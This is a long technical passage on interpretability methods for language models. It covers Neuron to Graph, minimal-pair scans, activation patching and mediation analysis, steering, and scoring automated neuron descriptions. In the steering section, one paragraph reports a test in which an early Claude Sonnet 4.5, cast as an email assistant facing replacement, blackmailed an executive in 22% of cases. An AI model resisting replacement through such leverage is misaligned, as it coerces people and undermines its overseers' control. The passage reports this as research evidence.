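Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compared autoencoders using an improved version of Neuron to Graph because they wanted to catch descriptions that are too broad. One feature, for example, activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave the description "stop" a high score, even though that description also covers every other use of the word. Catching this error requires applying the description to a lot of text, which takes a great deal of compute if GPT-4 has to predict every activation, but almost none if Neuron to Graph predicts them by looking up tokens in a tree.

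For each text, their version finds the shortest ending that still gives at least half the original activation, then tests which positions can become wildcards. It also adds a padding token at the beginning to see whether the feature depends on its position in the text. It samples examples randomly from the feature's activations instead of taking the strongest ones, which removes the main bias in the original test. It uses up to 16 examples to build the description and another 16 to measure recall.

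The results varied widely between features. One had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had 0.06 and 0.05. On average, features were easiest to describe in autoencoders that had many features but allowed only a few to be active at once. Features that are active on a large share of tokens also scored well, but only because they are trivial to predict.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions keep information that the model uses. They replaced the feature activations in layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the values predicted by the descriptions, after scaling each feature's predictions to fit its true activations as closely as possible. The autoencoder's decoder turned these values back into an internal state, and the rest of the model ran from there. The descriptions accounted for more of the model's ability to predict text than pairs of adjacent tokens could. This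 result is evidence about the descriptions as a whole and doesn't show that the model uses any particular feature.

The method works best in earlier layers, where features were easier to describe with token patterns but switching one off had a more diffuse effect on the output. Gao and colleagues chose it because it takes little compute, and they concede that it is "only able to capture very simple patterns".

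### What has replaced it

Researchers still use Neuron to Graph as a first step because it takes little compute. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to features that each describe a whole step of a model's reasoning instead of a single token. On school mathematics problems, the graphs reached an F1 of 0.79 with their least sparse autoencoder and 0.53 with the sparsest. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled each pattern in three to six words.

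Yang and colleagues take the higher score as a sign that the less sparse features have clearer meanings. But the scores may partly reflect how often the features are active, the problem Gao and colleagues found with dense features. On the same problems, the average feature in their Qwen-based autoencoder was active on 29% of steps. Always predicting "active" for a feature that common would give an F1 of 0.45. The graphs clearly beat that, but sparser features are active less often, which makes them harder to predict whether or not their meanings are clear.

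Foote's own later work groups examples by meaning instead of matching tokens. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024), each example gets a vector:

e = h ⊙ w

Here h is the internal state entering the MLP layer at the activating token, w is the neuron's input weights, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The entries of e sum to the number that goes into the activation function, so e shows which parts of the internal state produced the activation. Clustering these vectors groups examples that express the same idea in different words.

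Foote applied this to GPT-2 small, collecting up to 100 examples per neuron that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. In one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1, so someone reading the top 20 could easily have missed the rarer one. The website for browsing the clusters still uses the importance scores from Neuron to Graph to show which words mattered in each example.

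*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) also represents features as graphs, but does not perturb inputs. It links tokens that often appear near each other around a feature's strong activations, so a link between "everyone" and "except" means only that they occur together. In Neuron to Graph, the same link means that the activation at "except" fell when padding replaced "everyone", or that "everyone" worked as a substitute for another word.

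The main replacement for Neuron to Graph has been descriptions in plain language. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score them, and much later work follows the same approach. A phrase such as "animal names" covers words that appeared in none of the examples, which solves the biggest problem with exact tokens. Foote and colleagues pointed out early on that free-text descriptions are harder to search and compare automatically.

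Some newer methods try to keep the advantages of both. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a language model short token patterns with the unimportant words removed, and instructs it to look for literal patterns before proposing a meaning. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) have a language model write descriptions in a small formal language with one symbol for an exact string, one for all the forms of a word, and one for a category of meaning. For instance, "a time followed by p.m." becomes a category followed by an exact string. Descriptions can also specify a context, such as politics.

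On features from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, these descriptions were about as accurate as plain-language ones, usually shorter, and more consistent. When the researchers described the same feature several times from different samples of its examples, the descriptions were identical 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two plain-language methods. Features in later layers needed longer descriptions and more categories of meaning, which fits the fall in Neuron to Graph's scores. But comparing tokens can't show whether a text matches "any flower", so Boggust and colleagues need a language model to decide whether a description applies. An error in the score can therefore come from that model as well as from the description.

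*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) handles this by writing the rule and testing it in separate queries. Claude Haiku 5.5 first receives 30 tokens that belong to a set and 30 that don't, and writes a rule of at most 20 words. The outside tokens match the inside ones in length and frequency, so a rule can't succeed on those properties alone. The model then receives only the rule and has to pick out the members from a new list of tokens. According to the paper, this test still favours broad rules, because the new list contains a fixed number of tokens from each group instead of their true proportions.

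## Paired prompts: which units carry a change through to the answer

Neuron to Graph starts from one unit and looks for the words that activate it. An experimenter can also start from one change in the input, such as making the subject of a sentence plural, and look for the units that respond to it. This takes only one run on each version of the sentence, but to find out which of those units pass the change on to the answer, the experimenter has to alter the units themselves in further runs.

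### Scanning with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the property under study. In "The boy near the car" and "The boys near the car", that property is whether the subject is singular or plural. Other pairs swap "he" for "she" or change one number in a request. For each unit, the experimenter subtracts the activation on the first input from the activation on the second. A later token that both inputs share, such as "car", is a good place to measure this difference. At "boy" and "boys", the model receives two different vectors, so almost any unit can differ there. A difference at "car" means information about the subject has reached that position.

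A single pair is not enough, because "boys" differs from "boy" in spelling and frequency as well as in number. The experimenter therefore uses many nouns and adds control pairs, such as "boy" and "girl", in which the number stays the same. A unit that tracks number should change more for the singular-plural pairs than for the controls, and in a consistent direction.

Scanning many units at once produces false positives. If none of the 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B responded to number, and the experimenter tested each at the usual 5% level, about 12,000 would still pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves a threshold of about two in ten million per neuron and keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values of all m units from smallest to largest, finds the largest k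 for which

p₍k₎ ≤ (k/m) · q

and keeps the first k units. With q = 0.05, at most about 5% of the units kept should be false positives on average.

A tiny difference can pass either test given enough sentences. Let d̄ be a unit's average change over n pairs and s the standard deviation of those changes. The effect size is d̄/s, and the test statistic is √n · d̄/s. An effect size of 0.05 is negligible, but with 20,000 pairs it gives a statistic of 7.1, above the 5.2 or so that the Bonferroni correction requires here. The experimenter should therefore rank units by effect size and use the test only to rule out chance. The top units rank highly partly by luck, so the experimenter should also measure their effects again on new pairs.

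*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests does not fully solve this, because units in a random network really do respond to the difference between "boy" and "boys", which enter the network as different vectors. Running the same analysis on a random network shows how much of the result comes from training.

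### Two units that remember the subject

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the units that a recurrent network uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Their network had 1,300 units in two layers and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They wrote sets of sentences in singular and plural versions, with 600 sentences for each combination. In the hardest sets, a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". The network was right if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet".

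They fixed each unit at zero in turn and repeated the test. Accuracy on the hard sentences consistently fell to around chance for only two units, 988 and 776. Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 only when it was plural.

| Example | Unit removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
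| The boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| Sentences from real text | 776 | 93.9% | 75.3% |

With 600 sentences, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so drops of 33 and 44 points are far too large to have arisen by chance among 1,300 units. Removing unit 988 had no comparable effect on the sentences from real text, so testing only on those would not have revealed the effect.

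The wiring supports the result. Each unit in this kind of network has a memory cell, which it updates at every word:

C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · C̃_t

The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, and the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate C̃ enters. Between the subject and the verb, both number units kept f close to 1 and i mostly close to 0, so "cars" could not overwrite the number of "boy". A third unit, 1150, was active from the subject to the verb and had unusually strong connections that push f toward 1 and i toward 0 in both number units.

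Many other units also responded to number. Just after the subject appeared, a classifier could still predict from the rest of the network whether it was singular or plural. When the second noun, "cars", appeared, the classifier's predictions reversed because these units now carried that noun's number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on easy sentences, which have nothing misleading before the verb, more than removing random sets of ten did (p < 0.01).

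A scan at the word "boy" would therefore find both groups without showing that their functions differ. Comparing "the boy near the cars" with "the boys near the cars" just before the verb would separate them, because a unit that tracks whether the most recent noun is singular or plural has nearly the same activation in both.

### A dose raised step by step

An experiment can also vary the input across more than two levels. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Their units were directions in the residual stream, one for each of 171 emotion words. To find the direction for "afraid", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about frightened characters, averaged the model's internal states over those stories from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the average over all the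 emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. A direction's activation measures how far the model's internal state points along it.

In one prompt, a user reported taking a certain number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. The researchers varied only the number, from safe to dangerous doses, and measured the model's activations at the last token before its reply. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose became life-threatening.

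A steady trend is better evidence than a single pair, because an accidental feature of one number is unlikely to produce it. The trend could still be a response to large numbers in general. Prompts in which a larger number is good news can test for this, since the activation of "afraid" should fall as the number grows if it tracks the prompt's meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues used several templates and concluded that the directions do track meaning. These readings show that the dose affects the directions, but not whether the directions affect the model's advice.

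### Total, indirect and direct effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the part of a change's effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, from the part that does not. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their illness. The aspirin therefore mediates part of the drug's effect. In a language model, the change in the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a unit inside the model corresponds to the aspirin.

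Let M be the score of "greets" minus the score of "greet", before the softmax. M(x, a) is its value when the model runs on input x with the unit held at activation a. The changed input is x′, and the unit's own activations on x and x′ are a and a′.

Total effect = M(x′, a′) − M(x, a)

Indirect effect = M(x, a′) − M(x, a)

Direct effect = M(x′, a) − M(x, a)

The indirect effect is the change in the model's answer when the sentence stays the same but the unit is given the activation it has on the changed sentence. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the sentence changes but the unit is held at its original activation. Copying an activation from one run into another is called activation patching.

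Suppose M is 3 for "The boy near the car" and −2 for "The boys near the car", so the total effect is −5. Two invented units, A and B, are both 1 in the first prompt and 0 in the second. The table gives M when the experimenter patches A, for three ways the model might combine the units.

| Run | Effects add up: M = −2 + 2A + 3B | Either unit is enough: M = −2 + 5·max(A, B) | Both are needed: M = −2 + 5AB |
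|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Original sentence, A from the changed run | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Changed sentence | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Changed sentence, A from the original run | 0 | 3 | −2 |

In the first model, the indirect effect of A is 1 − 3 = −2 and the direct effect is 0 − 3 = −3, which add up to the total effect of −5. Patching in the other direction gives an effect of the same size. Restoring A in the changed sentence raises M from −2 to 0, which recovers two of the five points, or 40%.

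The two patching directions give different results in the other models. When either unit is enough, putting A's changed value into the original sentence has no effect, because B still produces the answer, but restoring A in the changed sentence brings back the whole answer. When both units are needed, the first patch removes the answer and the second has no effect. The indirect and direct effects add up to 0 when either unit is enough and −10 when both are needed, although the total effect is −5 in both models.

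In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend treating the two directions of patching as separate tests. Noising, which patches activations from the changed run into the original, shows whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising, which patches activations from the original run into the changed one, shows whether the component is sufficient to restore that behaviour. A component can pass either test and fail the other, so it is safest to run both.

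Restoring one late component can also bring back the answer without restoring the earlier ones. In one invented example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring only the head has no effect, since "Peace" is still missing. To see which components pass information to which, researchers use path patching, which sends the patched value to only one chosen later component.

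### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". They then replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. They measured y, the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, and expressed each effect as a proportional change in y.

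In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", so their ratio y is 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and y is 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Averaged over the prompts, the total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. In a small GPT-2 with random weights it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training.

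Next, they kept the profession in place and gave neurons the activations they have after "man" or "woman". Patching about 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as patching all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. To test attention heads, they changed the pronoun in longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of all 144, and the first six heads chosen came from layers 4 and 5. But many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so a small group can match the total partly because the effects of the others cancel out.

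The separate effects of all the neurons in the small model add up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the researchers patched them all at once. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce each other. Part of the gap probably comes from measuring effects as a ratio. If two neurons each triple y, each has an effect of 2 on its own, but together they multiply y by 9, an effect of 8, even if neither influences the other. The heads' separate effects, by contrast, added up to within 12% of their joint effect in every model.

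Finlayson and colleagues later applied the method to verb agreement. They gave single neurons in transformers the activation each would have had with a plural subject, and measured how much the prediction of the verb changed, as Lee and colleagues describe.

### Random noise or a matched word

Patching can find only the components that handle the difference between two inputs, so the result depends on the choice of second input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with the same phrase in Italian finds components that deal with language, and pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Neither pair will reveal a component that makes the answer a place, because both prompts in each pair call for a place.

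Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added random noise to a sentence instead of choosing a second one to compare it with. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and saved its internal states. In a second run, they added noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word embeddings to the vectors of the subject's tokens. In a third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run.

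The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the last token of the subject. They also froze the MLPs in their noisy state while restoring earlier states. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that these states affect the answer through those MLPs.

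In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the experiment with matched words. They built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", with the same number of tokens in both prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping the words gave a much weaker one. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

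Some of that gap is expected, because restoring a state after noise can bring back more. Noise wipes out everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark, while swapping in the Colosseum keeps that fact. But noise also disrupts parts of the model that the experimenter did not mean to test, as Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Attention heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

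On normal sentences, the name mover heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John" in the same way, as they should. Adding noise to the second "John" instead made them split their attention, with 0.26 going to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers fully recovered the answer after the word swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). With noise, one early head that helps with the task appeared to harm it.

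The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise, the model can still give the right answer. I would use matched words wherever they exist. Swapping them in does not always give weaker or more diffuse results than adding noise. On some arithmetic tasks, Zhang and Nanda found that swaps located the important MLP layers more sharply.

The original finding also depended on two other choices: how many layers were restored at once and how the effect was measured. Restoring several layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each alone, so the result describes a group of layers rather than one. With word swaps, the last token of the subject had 4.3 times the effect of its middle tokens when the researchers measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured the difference between the scores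 of the two answers.

Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. In the swapped sentences about John and Mary, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so patching a head that works against the answer could lower that probability by at most 0.03, which barely reaches the cut-off for detection. Measuring probability missed one known head of this kind, but measuring the difference in scores detected it.

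Later work has also weakened the idea that facts are stored at one site. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) used the settings of Meng and colleagues and found that the pattern was less stable than they had reported and absent for many individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between the places found by restoring states and the places where editing the model's weights changes a fact. Restoring a state shows that it contains information the rest of the model can use, but the weights that produced that information may be elsewhere. These results still support a role for middle MLP layers in recalling facts, but a less concentrated one than the noise experiment suggested.

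### Cancellation and compensation

A unit can respond strongly to a change and have no effect on the answer because the next layer cancels its output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart did not. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked this pattern. Many of the classic patching experiments used GPT-2, so they would not have revealed it.

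The researchers scaled one layer's contribution up or down to test whether the next layer responds to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer counteract it more strongly. Removing it often had the reverse effect, especially in early layers, where the next layer added back some of what was missing.

The cancellation happens only in some directions. If a small push Δ enters a layer along certain directions, the layer adds roughly λΔ, leaving (1 + λ)Δ. For the 50 directions in which the previous layer's contribution was strongest, λ clustered around −1, which cancels the push, and around 0.5, which strengthens it by half. These directions covered only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so they may not be typical of the rest. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones, but they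 did not test this directly.

Compensation causes the opposite error by making a unit that matters look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might have encouraged spare copies.

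Heimersheim and Nanda estimate the compensation found in that work at about 70%. At that rate, if a head adds 2.0 to the score of an answer, removing it lowers the score by only 0.6. An experimenter who measures only this drop would underestimate the head's contribution by a factor of more than three. Restoring the head in the changed run can give a better estimate, as in the invented model where either unit was enough. The experimenter can also hold later components at their original activations while removing the head, so that they cannot compensate.

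### States that no input produces

Patching one unit combines its activation from one run with all the other activations from another, and real text may never produce that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the model's natural states, described by two numbers, fill a circle of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Copying the first number from the first state into the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. For any other shape except a box whose sides line up with the units, trying enough combinations will also produce a state outside the shape.

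They also found unnatural states in practice with three methods: shifting a state along an average difference, replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching directions that a search had matched to a chosen variable. An unnatural state can be harmless. For example, if later layers multiply the state by a matrix W, any deviation v for which Wv = 0 has no effect on the product. A patch is more worrying when it produces the expected answer through a pathway that the model never uses on real text, because the experiment then seems to confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason.

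Copying the whole state at a token avoids mismatched numbers within that state, but it no longer isolates one unit. Another approach is to check how unusual each patched activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the models that score answers during training, records a component's normal activations, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and calculates

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

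It flags a patch if D is above 2, and treats a flagged patch as a likely error if it also changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference. For a single neuron with normally distributed activations, only about 5% of ordinary values exceed 2. But D grows with the number of dimensions. For an attention head whose output has 64 independent dimensions, a typical ordinary activation has a D of about 8, so the default threshold of 2 would flag nearly every patch. The test of output change is also hard to interpret, because a component that matters should have a large effect too. A flag is a reason to repeat the test with other prompts, but it does not show that the result is false.

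### Ranking the candidates

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit, so researchers usually start by ranking the units with the attribution-patching estimate, (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two prompts by the answer's sensitivity to that unit. Suppose three units change by −3.5, −0.1 and −1.5, and their sensitivities are 0.01, 1.0 and 0.8. Their scores are −0.035, −0.1 and −1.2. Ranking by change in activation alone would put the first unit at the top, although the answer hardly depends on it, and ranking by sensitivity alone would pick the second, which barely changed. The estimate is largest in magnitude for the third unit, which both changes and affects the answer.

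The score can miss some units, depending on the run in which the experimenter measures the slope. For example, a unit with an active backup can have a slope near zero in the original run and a steep one in the changed run. It is therefore worth ranking the units in both runs and then patching the top candidates exactly, along with some random units for comparison.

### Steering as a further test

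Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the model's internal state without copying anything from another run:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. Sofroniew and colleagues used this to test whether their emotion directions influence the model's stated preferences. They presented 64 activities in pairs, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and used the model's choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the activation of "blissful" while the model processed the activity, and −0.74 with that of "hostile".

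They then steered the model at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half as controls. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against a given rival would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlation measured without steering predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than one successful intervention, because we would not expect a general disturbance of the model to produce effects in the same order.

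Steering shows that a direction can influence an answer, but not how much of the effect of a particular prompt change normally passes through that direction. The preference experiment, for instance, gives little evidence about the Tylenol prompt. To test this, an experimenter could give the model the prompt with the dangerous dose, hold the "afraid" direction at the activation it has for a safe dose, and see whether the advice becomes less urgent.

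The strength also matters, because a direction can have different effects at different strengths. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of cases. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased the rate, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Testing only one strength would have given a misleading description of the direction.

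Weak steering can also fail if the next layer cancels it. Patrawala and colleagues found that this cancellation begins to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than doubled. They suggest the cancellation may explain why earlier work had to raise features to as much as ten times their highest natural activation to change the text. Such extreme values make unnatural states more likely, so a steering result at normal strength is better evidence about what the model does on ordinary text. Patrawala and colleagues propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel, which might make the extreme values unnecessary.

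## Testing a description on new inputs

Patching can show that a unit affects an answer, but not what the unit responds to. To find that out, researchers usually give the unit's top-activating examples to an explainer model, which writes a description such as "names of rivers". The description implies whether the unit should activate on any other text. A researcher can test this by running the subject model on new texts, including some that fit the description and some that nearly do, and measuring the unit's activation on each.

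### Explain, simulate, compare

In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe how it works:

1. GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from its training data, and the program keeps the five excerpts with the highest activations for the neuron.
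2. GPT-4 receives these excerpts as a list of tokens and activations and writes a short description.
3. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives the description and some unseen excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
4. The program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two. With a_t for the real activation at token t, s_t for the simulated one, and bars for averages over all the scoring texts, it is

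r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (s_t − s̄)²]

Suppose a neuron's activations on "The muddy river flooded" are 0, 0, 8, 0. A simulation of 0, 0, 4, 0 scores 1, because correlation ignores scale. A simulation of 0, 4, 4, 0 scores 0.58, because it wrongly predicts activation at "muddy".

Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and scores were lower for larger subject models. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a weaker explainer model, ordinary text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, the average score of its descriptions of random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The same change in prompt format made almost no difference with GPT-4.

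OpenAI also searched for directions in the activations of layer 10 that were easy to describe. Its program started from a random direction, described it, adjusted it to raise the description's score, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718. This suggests that single neurons were part of the problem, but the model may not use a direction that was selected for being easy to describe.

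Another way to raise scores was to revise the descriptions. GPT-4 invented possible counterexamples, the program measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the description to fit the results. For example, if the "don't stop" feature from the work on Neuron to Graph were described as just "stop", the sentence "The bus stop is closed" would test that description. If the feature stayed inactive, the description would be too broad. This step is a perturbation experiment, and newer agents such as SAGE and InterpAgent design many of their own test inputs.

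Without tests on new inputs, a description only summarises a correlation. OpenAI acknowledged that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### How top examples mislead

A unit's top examples depend on the text they come from. Suppose a unit responds to one side defeating another. Its top examples would be match results in a collection of sports reports and verdicts in a collection of court records. An explainer model would write a different description for each collection, and each description would look right for its own collection.

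Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem in BERT and named it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal states and partly to the text collections, which cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

In the extreme case, no text in the collection activates the unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such "dead" features made up as much as 29% of the features in some sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2. They tried to activate a sample of them with 1,600 inputs per feature, based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses in the model's output. In the residual stream, 62% of the sampled features activated on at least one input, compared with 9% in MLP layers. Many of the features were therefore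 dead only on the texts researchers had tried. However, most of the successful inputs consisted of one token after the marker that begins a text, so they don't show that the features activate on ordinary sentences.

A unit's strongest activations can be unrepresentative even within one collection of inputs. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead groups the inputs and gives each group its own description. One neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" activated for a highly diverse set of concepts.

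A simpler remedy is to give the explainer model examples from the whole range of activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared this with using only the top examples, on more than 500 SAE features. Descriptions based only on top examples were concise and good at excluding texts that don't activate the feature, but missed many texts that activate it weakly. Descriptions based on the whole range missed fewer of these, but some were too broad to mean much. Using a better explainer model made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B's, and both resembled descriptions written by a person.

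### Precision and recall for one description

A description has low precision if it covers many texts that don't activate the unit, and low recall if it leaves out many that do. Suppose a researcher tests a unit on 30 texts and ten of them activate it. Six of the ten mention rivers, three mention canals or lakes, and one is about a bank loan. The table compares two descriptions of the unit.

| Description | Texts that fit it | Of these, texts that activate the unit | Precision | Recall |
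|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of rivers | 8 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Bodies of water | 18 | 9 | 9/18 = 0.50 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

The two descriptions have nearly the same F1 (0.67 and 0.64), but their errors differ. The narrow one leaves out canals and lakes, which activate the unit, while the broad one covers nine texts about water that don't. To improve either description, the researcher should look at the texts it gets wrong.

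Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions this way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that fit it. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each. To check "all", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. To check "only", they searched a large collection for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description. They then checked the data by hand and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

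On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50, and F1 0.56. About a third of the texts that should have activated a neuron did not, and half of the texts that did activate it fell outside its description. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One described as "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 but not on 2003. These descriptions were among the best-scoring 0.6%.

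Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. OpenAI scored each neuron on five texts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error will lower the score only if a random text contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, the error would go undetected 99.5% of the time, even though half of the description's predictions are wrong. Testing the description on sentences written to contain "2001" reveals the error immediately.

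The test was somewhat strict on the descriptions because it counted any activation above zero as a response. If a neuron responds strongly to years and very weakly to prices, a description that mentions only years would lose recall for missing the prices. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and OpenAI's score, but OpenAI's scores for all 300 neurons were between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow could hide a real relationship.

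Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether that includes all Italian food or just pizza toppings, and the precision and recall depend on which reading the experimenter chooses. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing descriptions.

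### Does the unit carry the concept?

Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the described neurons mediate the concept. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving it the activation it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They measured the share of such swaps that produced the expected answer.

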